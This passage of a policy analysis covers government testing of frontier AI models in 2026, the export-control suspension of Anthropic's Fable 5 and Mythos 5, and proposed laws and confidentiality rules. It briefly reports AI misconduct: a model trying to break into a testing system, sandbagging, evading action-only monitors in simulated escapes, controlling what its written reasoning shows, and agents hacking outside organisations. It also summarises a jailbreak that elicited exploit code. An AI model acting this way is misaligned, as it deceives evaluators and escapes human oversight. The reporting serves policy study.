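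Harder tests are expensive to build. A company asked Chris Canal's testing firm, EquiStamp, for a version of a popular benchmark in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that EquiStamp would have to buy information about these flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where foreign governments also bid. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, and each becomes much less useful as a test once the software's maker fixes it. An intelligence agency that already knew of suitable flaws could avoid this expense, which is one practical argument for giving the work to the NSA.

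Models can also spoil a test by cheating, which makes them look more capable than they are when it succeeds. In one UK AI Security Institute exercise that a mistake had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing system. The institute treats its counts of cheating as minimums because its monitor may miss some cases. A model may also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which makes it look less capable than it is. Researchers call this sandbagging. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, much of what they know about it comes from reading the reasoning that models write as they work.

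That evidence is getting weaker. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In simulated escapes from weak test environments, recent models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of these changes came faster than they had expected. These findings don't show that current models are hiding their abilities from governments, but if the trend continues, testers who see a low score will find it harder to tell whether the model couldn't do the task or didn't try.

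Some testers think that testing before release starts too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad goals could do harm during training or in the company's own tests. The incidents of summer 2026 support this, as they all happened before or apart from any public release. UK AISI now says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are emerging earlier, during development. Testing at intervals during training would help, and UK AISI has suggested doing this throughout a model's life. But unfinished models change quickly, so each result would go out of date sooner and testers would have many more models to examine.

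### How many testers a government needs

Suppose developers release 30 covered models a year and the government examines each for 30 days. That makes 900 days of testing in a 365-day year:

30 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 2.5

On average, two or three tests would be running at any time. The figure of 30 is only an illustration, but it is not unreasonably high. Neil Chilson counted six releases in three months in the spring, a rate of 24 a year, not counting important updates to existing models.

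Models are not released at even intervals, however. If release dates were random, four or more tests would overlap on almost a quarter of days. An agency with three teams would be short-staffed on those days and have at least one idle team on quieter days. If each team had ten people, which is also an assumption, the agency would need 30 testers normally and at least 40 at busy times, plus more staff to write up results and build the next set of tests.

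CAISI has fewer than 200 staff, according to The Next Web, and they also work on standards and assess foreign models. Few people have the skills to test a frontier model, and AI companies pay them more than the government does. Many of the best candidates have worked for those companies, which can cause political trouble. The White House pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became CAISI's director. Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job.

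In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes borrowing testers from research centres the United States already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings, cybersecurity experience and Defense Department contracts. They could assess models while officials kept the final decision. Liu admits that involving another organisation would take more time and money. More people would also handle each unreleased model, but borrowing testers seems a better way to cover busy months than hiring enough permanent staff for the busiest ones.

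### A compulsory test without a veto

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would make CAISI's tests compulsory for the most capable models but let developers decide whether to release them. This would fix one weakness of the present system, which is that companies can decline to take part. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went through the blueprint clause by clause that month to see what the proposal would need to work.

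Khan does not think such a test would be much of a barrier. She calls it "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement." A developer that released a model despite a serious warning from CAISI could lose customers, and anyone the model harmed could sue. Khan thinks this pressure would work for most risks but not for catastrophes, which a lawsuit cannot undo. She also sees a benefit in the design, which avoids giving one government censor control over what companies may release.

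Khan's sharper criticism is of the rule that lets a developer go ahead if CAISI misses its deadline, which would make the requirement weakest when the agency was busiest. In the illustration above, that could happen on nearly a quarter of days if the agency had only three teams. Developers could make it more likely, even unintentionally, by submitting several models at once. She suggests either giving CAISI enough money to keep up or allowing a limited extension when it misses a deadline.

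An extension seems the better safeguard, since nobody can predict the busy periods accurately. It would have to be short and available only once. Otherwise, a slow agency could delay a model for months, giving the agency the veto that OpenAI wanted to avoid. Congress could also let CAISI prioritize the models with the most worrying early results.

CAISI would need more than money to get the tests ready. Khan reads the draft House bill of June as implying about $100 million a year for the agency, but she expects skilled staff and classified computing to be harder to get than ordinary computing power for tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to test for loss of control and for the point at which AI starts to speed up its own development, but there is no agreed way to measure either. The blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods with the companies. Khan accepts that the agency needs their expertise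 but wants it to publish the methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say.

She also warns Congress against ending state laws too soon. OpenAI wants the federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. If the state laws ended first and CAISI took years to set up its tests, the country would have less oversight in the meantime than it has now. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws in force until CAISI had shown that it could complete tests on time.

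### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Meta and Nvidia were not among the five companies with CAISI agreements in May, while Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord.

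The accord had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

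Government testers at CAISI examine what a model can do, while auditors check whether a company's controls work. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the accord's controls are meant to stop models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The summer's failure was similar, and a test just before release would not have prevented it.

| | Voluntary government test | OpenAI's compulsory test | Auditor under the accord |
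|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model's abilities and safeguards | The same, for the most capable models | The company's safety controls |
| Timing | Before release, if the developer agrees | Before public release, with a legal deadline | Hired by December 31, with no date for finishing |
| Who chooses the examiner | Government | Government | The company |
| After a bad result | The developer decides | The developer decides and publishes its response | The company decides, and a board committee reviews compliance |

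An auditor who works at a company all year could see internal models that no government tester receives. But the company chooses the auditor, and Khan doubts that enough qualified auditors exist. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government staff could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and more independently than a new private industry could. Her argument is more convincing for auditing companies than for testing models, since five or six companies may produce 30 models a year.

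Under the accord, the companies must hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the first auditors may have to start work without knowing what they are supposed to check.

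## Powers to delay or withdraw a model

A government needs a legal power to delay or withdraw a model against its developer's wishes. In June 2026 the US government used export control law for this, ten days after President Trump signed an order describing government review as voluntary.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. In the weeks before, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were probably unavoidable.

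Within three days the government had learned of a weakness in Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

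The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that Sacks described it as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models over a single narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new ones.

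The government eased the controls in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The fullest account of the terms is Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic made four broader commitments:

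- It will give government testers earlier access to models that materially advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, and assign staff to help.
- It will promptly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and share its fixes for testing.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for the industry.

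Anthropic lists no promise from the government about when it might impose such controls again.

### Whether the government was right

The government had good reason to worry. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities, and only safeguards kept Fable 5's users from using similar ones. Once officials learned that those safeguards had failed in one place, they could not be sure they would hold elsewhere. By Sacks's account, officials asked for a fix before they used the law, and they lifted the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had made one. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the controls on itself, writing that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

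Anthropic's best argument is that the order did little to stop attackers. If models still on sale could do everything described in Amazon's report, attackers could do the same things after Fable 5 was withdrawn. The letter also gave no specific details of the concern, which made it harder for Anthropic to respond. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign employees could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

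There was also reason to suspect that the government was acting on a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company in a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new controls. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic, although most of it comes from Anthropic. The company reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But Anthropic's tests cover only the technique Amazon reported, and officials were also worried about what else might get past the safeguards.

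Even if the government was right about the danger, its remedy was poorly suited to it, because the order excluded people by nationality when anyone might have used the jailbreak. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 while a British hospital lost it. Export controls govern what reaches foreigners, so they gave Commerce no direct way to order Anthropic to repair the safeguards for everyone.

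Testing before release did not prevent any of this, but nobody can try every prompt, so the testers did not necessarily do badly. Officials should also act on new evidence. But a developer that cooperates with voluntary tests has no assurance that the government will leave its model on the market, and there is no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before officials step in. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to find. A government could use such a scale to explain its decisions, though it would be unwise to let developers do the scoring alone.

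### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The bureau can use an "is informed" letter to notify a company confidentially that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but Rozenshtein writes that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

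A company has limited means of challenging these decisions in court. The Export Control Reform Act, the law behind the regulations, exempts the decisions from the statute that companies normally use to sue federal agencies. The company is left mainly with claims that the agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the letter's legal basis is strained. One provision Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. Commerce did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security.

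The main dispute is over what counts as an export. Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. An engineer who handles a model's weights probably receives technology in this sense, but a customer who sends questions and gets answers never sees the weights or the code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it.

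Commerce could respond that access lets foreigners copy the model through distillation, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The Harvard essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that computers run. The regulations exclude object code from the rule on releases to foreigners, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Rozenshtein suggests a more promising argument, that some of the model's answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use certain controlled items, including tools for cyberattacks, so instructions for building such a tool might qualify. This would support restricting dangerous answers. But to justify cutting foreigners off from the whole model, which also drafts letters and summarises contracts, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could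 not reliably block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never have to decide the question in that case.

### The review of GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had been previewing the model to officials for about a month when two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, asked the company to release it first to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

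OpenAI agreed, and *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company opened the model to around 20 companies on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the approval process as sharing names with the government and receiving feedback. In OpenAI's own tests, the most powerful version, Sol, found the beginnings of an attack on the Firefox and Chrome browsers but did not produce a working one. CAISI then tested GPT-5.6 further, while OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7, OpenAI announced that the public would get the model two days later.

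It is less clear whether OpenAI could have refused. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted." But a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

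The official may have been right about the law, since OpenAI had received no known order. But the company announced the limited release two weeks after Commerce's letter to Anthropic, and had good reason to wonder what would happen if it refused. Companies are less free to decline a voluntary review when the same government can take a model off the market overnight.

The outcome was still much better than in Anthropic's case. The public waited 13 more days for a new model, and nobody lost one they were already using. This is a good argument for raising concerns before release. But officials did not explain what standard GPT-5.6 had to meet. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warned that a system without published criteria or appeals would let the government favour some companies over others. OpenAI objected that the process kept its best tools from network defenders and others.

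### What section 3(c) rules out

The same White House official told Axios that Executive Order 14409 bars mandatory licensing. The order's text in the Federal Register is narrower, because section 3(c) applies only to section 3.

An agency therefore cannot cite section 3, which creates the voluntary framework, as its authority for a licensing system. But the clause does not forbid licences under other laws, and section 5 leaves every agency's legal authority unchanged. Congress gave Commerce its authority over exports, so the department's letter to Anthropic was compatible with the order. A developer could not have sued to enforce section 3(c) even if the clause had been broader, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

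The clause gives developers some protection, because officials would need to find authority elsewhere to make the 30-day review compulsory, but events in June showed that they could find it quickly.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The EU law that requires developers to report on their models also gives the EU power to withdraw them. Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that the AI Office would first demand documents, then evaluate the model, including its source code, before seeking a withdrawal. Article 93 of the *EU AI Act* allows a withdrawal where it is "necessary and appropriate". The Act calls this a request, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores it.

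Before making a request, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Anthropic made similar promises to the US government but did not describe them as legally binding.

The office has used these powers cautiously since they took effect in August. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers dispute how far the Act reaches, and it is unclear whether it covers a model that escapes during testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human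 direction’*, 2026). As of early December, the office does not appear to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

It is unclear whether the office could act within days. The law seems to allow this because the dialogue is optional, but the European Commission calls less formal technical discussions its "first tool of choice". Christoph adds that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small. When the Commission gained similar powers over large online platforms in 2023, it opened cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. That pace would be too slow if a model were helping criminals attack hospitals, though it may be acceptable when a developer's paperwork is poor.

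The Commission is also still writing its procedures. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a draft under which companies could see the evidence in their case only through outside advisers. This would protect other companies' secrets but make it harder for a developer's own engineers to correct a technical mistake.

### What a blocking law could look like

The most detailed American proposal is section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The risk must be that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by helping someone make a weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight or escaping control.

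In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The provisional order would expire after 45 days. A final order would require written findings and expire after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only with new findings. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the developer could demand a quick hearing where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

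| | Export-control letter | EU AI Act, Article 93 | FRONTIER Act, section 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | National security, as applied to exports | "Necessary and appropriate" | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Warning to the developer | None required | Optional dialogue | Notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless too urgent |
| Automatic expiry | None | None | 45 days if provisional, 90 if final |
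| Ways to challenge it | Limited court review | EU courts | Quick hearing, then federal court |
| Use by December 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No known withdrawal or recall | None, as it is only a bill |

If section 8 had been law in June, the Secretary would have had to explain how Fable 5 could cause a catastrophe. The flaws Amazon reported seem far too minor to do that, so the case would have depended on what a broader jailbreak might allow. The order would also have had to state the conditions for lifting it and any fix that would remove the danger. The U.S. House text allows restrictions on particular uses or safeguards, so Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to block requests to find vulnerabilities and left other uses unrestricted.

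The bill might not have ended the dispute any sooner, because a provisional order could last 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June controls. Anthropic's main defence, that GPT-5.5 could do the same thing, might also have failed. The bill excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere, but only if the source is not a foundation model. The drafters presumably wanted to stop developers from defending one dangerous model by pointing to another. But the rule could lead the government to withdraw one model while equally capable ones stay on sale.

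Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which should prevent them from using another law to avoid Section 8's limits. But Commerce could describe the next letter as a measure against foreign military intelligence, one of the grounds it cited in June. If Congress wants the limits to hold, it should specify when export controls may still apply to ordinary use of a model.

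A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the power to the Department of Homeland Security instead. It would also require developers to maintain the ability to slow down or shut off their models, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). This requirement would be a useful addition to section 8, because a developer without that ability couldn't obey an order to stop a model.

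Penalties under section 8 could reach $10 million a day, or about $3.7 billion over a year, and deliberate violations would be a crime. Amodei would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue, which would keep them meaningful as companies grow, and raise them for repeat violations.

### The prior-restraint objection

American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", government orders that forbid speech before it happens. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War because the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a ban.

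Software can also count as speech. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that export licensing of encryption source code was an unconstitutional prior restraint, partly because officials had too much discretion and their decisions lacked prompt court review. The full court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. But the June letter came from the department that ran that licensing, under the same regulations, and had similar weaknesses.

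Critics of a government power to block a model can argue that the model's answers are text, that its developer's choices shape them, and that the public has a right to receive them. An order to withdraw a model stops millions of harmless answers in order to prevent a few dangerous ones.

Defenders of these powers can reply that the government is regulating what a model does, not its opinions. Working attack code is more like a burglar's tool than a pamphlet, and courts are more lenient towards rules that don't target a message. This reply is strong for an agent that breaks into computers by itself, but weaker for a model that explains in plain English how a security flaw works, since a textbook might do the same.

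A blocking law would be safer from a First Amendment challenge if it had strict procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required a film censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Section 8 puts the burden of proof on the government, but the developer has to ask for the hearing, and 45 days is a long time for an order that no judge has approved. Congress could require Commerce to seek a judge's approval within a few days of a provisional order, with classified evidence heard in private.

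The objection is strongest for open-weight models, because posting a file for anyone to download resembles publishing a book more than running an online service does. A power to block release also matters most for these models.

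## Protecting the information and limiting its misuse by government

A government that tests unreleased models collects secrets that spies and thieves want. It also gains power over the companies that share those secrets. Secrecy protects against theft but makes abuse of that power harder to detect, so governments have to decide what to keep secret and what to publish.

### What a thief could take

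If testers find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, anyone who reads their report could use the prompt to misuse the model until the developer fixes the problem. Test records may also describe flaws in software that its makers don't yet know about. The most valuable thing to steal is the model itself. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't cut off that person's access.

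The Congressional Research Service warns that gathering model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A breach at a government testing centre might reveal the weaknesses of every leading model, whereas a breach at one developer would reveal information about only that developer's models. Federal agencies do lose data. *AI is changing both sides of FOIA. Here's how agencies should prepare* (Bisht, 2026) reports that a hacktivist group claimed to have obtained records from the Department of Homeland Security, and that the leak exposed employees' contact details. Agencies presumably protect classified test results better than they protect contact details.

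### Legal protections

Executive Order 14409 calls for "appropriate" confidentiality and security terms for government access to covered models, but leaves the details to the unpublished August framework. Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether officials must delete a model when the 30 days end. Since the order creates no enforceable rights, developers have to rely on contracts and other laws, such as the Trade Secrets Act, which makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without authorisation.

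Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but agencies may withhold records that fall under an exemption. Three exemptions matter most to developers:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information.
- Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects from disclosure. Courts have sometimes disagreed about which laws qualify, according to a list kept by the Justice Department.
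- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

Exemption 3 protects records only while the other law it relies on remains in force. For records about AI testing, the government has relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. That act was due to lapse at the end of September 2026 unless Congress renewed it, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

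Another law created a programme for protected critical infrastructure information in 2002. Under it, a company can voluntarily send the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure and ask for protection. If CISA accepts the request, the information is exempt from FOIA and from state public-records laws. Regulators can't use it against the company, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit if the company submitted it in good faith. Only trained people who need the information may see it, and officials who leak it can go to prison.

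The programme would suit a report that a model can attack power companies, but probably not a description of how the developer trained the model. A developer that sent its report only to CAISI or the NSA could not count on this protection. Because the programme covers only voluntary submissions, developers could lose its protection if Congress made reporting compulsory.

These laws restrict what officials may disclose, but they don't stop a hacker. For that, it matters more where the model runs during a test:

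| Where the model runs | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own systems | The weights stay with the developer | The developer may see officials' secret test questions |
| An ordinary government system | Officials control the test and its records | A thief could steal the model from the government |
| A classified network in a secure facility | Officials can use secret knowledge, and outsiders have great difficulty getting in | An insider could leak the model, and few testers have the necessary clearance |

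Most tests seem best run on the developer's own systems, because this avoids making another copy of the weights. Tests that rely on secrets about weapons or foreign hackers need a classified network.

### The unpublished framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic at a meeting about it on August 4. The framework was still not public when CBS News reported on it in September.

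Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the document was still changing. A White House official told Axios that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified. Neil Chilson, who favours light regulation, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works."

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the framework on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first records the group received totaled 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. On October 30 the government withheld everything else it had found, despite reaching an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

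*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) lists the records the government withheld. One is the framework itself, which is only seven pages long. Another 28 are messages, mostly emails, to AI companies about which trusted partners may use a model before its release. The last is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering its legal authority for the programme.

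The government has a good case for withholding the partners' names. It says they come from confidential customer lists, and publishing them would show foreign hackers where to look for an unreleased model. Its case for withholding the whole framework is weaker. The government cited Exemption 1, but Protect Democracy points out that the executive order calls only for the benchmarking to be classified. The White House official's remark in August also suggests that the framework was not classified then. Even if some passages are secret, it is hard to believe that officials must withhold every paragraph. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the question by early November.

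Secrecy causes problems even if officials behave well. California legislators had to consider their own AI standards without seeing the federal ones. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that large companies that have read the rules have an advantage over those that haven't. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Protect Democracy, 2026) adds that the administration has a history of favouring some companies and retaliating against others. There is no public evidence that officials have used the framework to favour or retaliate against companies, but outsiders would have trouble finding any while the rules and decisions are secret.

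Records requests are also slow, so a model may be out of date by the time an agency responds. The federal backlog reached a record high in fiscal year 2025, and the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to process a simple request, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

### CAISI's independence

CAISI's agreements with developers did not provide for public transparency even under President Biden, but the agency published some of its findings. In June 2026 the White House told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The pause came amid concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said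 only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

The halt was partial. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) cites this assessment in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. He also complains that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI plan had called for. Those findings seem unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

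The White House has also moved closer to running CAISI. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two unnamed former officials.

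CAISI was in a weak position to resist. It has had no permanent director since July, and its budget is $10 million a year. Critics told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both are possible, and no public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But if CAISI routinely published its results, a missing or softened report would be easier to notice.

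### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest evidence that the government might punish a developer comes from outside the testing programme. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). Gizmodo reports that the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the technology for "any lawful purpose".

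Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

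The military is legitimately concerned that it can't rely on a model that a supplier might change or restrict during an operation. But any company that runs its own closed model has similar control. That concern justifies treating Anthropic differently only if Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to use that control against the military's wishes.

Nothing suggests that the Pentagon used test results against Anthropic. Still, the dispute gives developers a reason to be less candid with government testers. A company that finds a serious weakness in its safeguards may wonder whether another part of the government will use its report in a contract dispute.

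### American testers before British ones

In September 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. He added that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies", Stan reports.

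The request came as Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI and offered it only to a group of American organisations. The company said it was working with the government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

A short period of exclusive American testing has some justification, because an unreleased model is more likely to leak when more organisations hold it. If the tests lead to a software fix, British users benefit too. But Britain also needs to know what attackers will soon be able to do so that it can warn its hospitals and banks, and it may get that information late or not at all. The United States also loses a second opinion from an experienced testing team.

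Britain's experience is discouraging for other countries without frontier developers. UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget and years of experience with these companies, but neither guarantees it access to an American model. According to Axios, even countries with close ties to Washington did not know in August whether foreign governments could become trusted partners.

These countries can test public versions, though only with the safeguards on unless the developer agrees to remove them. They can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. A jurisdiction with a large market can also require access by law, as the EU has done, but if a small country tried this, developers might sell their models elsewhere first. Several small countries could share a testing institute and negotiate together, which would at least give developers a reason to deal with them.

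### The NSA's several roles

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for covered models and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The officials the director must consult can't overrule the decision.

The NSA also spies on foreign networks, and a model that finds unknown software flaws could help it do so. The agency can report a flaw so that the software's maker can repair it, or keep the flaw secret and exploit it, which leaves it open to anyone else who finds it. A June 2026 presidential memorandum tells officials to make the most advanced models widely available to national security staff, according to the Congressional Research Service. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* raises the concern that government could end up using harmful capabilities that companies build or test.

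The same memorandum bans the use of advanced AI for unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The limit is modest because unlawful surveillance was already illegal.

The NSA is still worth involving because it knows more about hacking than any civilian agency and has secure facilities. In a letter to the White House, Republican Senator Ted Budd (2026) called the NSA's expertise critical and asked officials to let CAISI work with the NSA and publish its research where possible.

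### Remedies and their costs

None of the main remedies would require the government to publish its secret tests.

| Remedy | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
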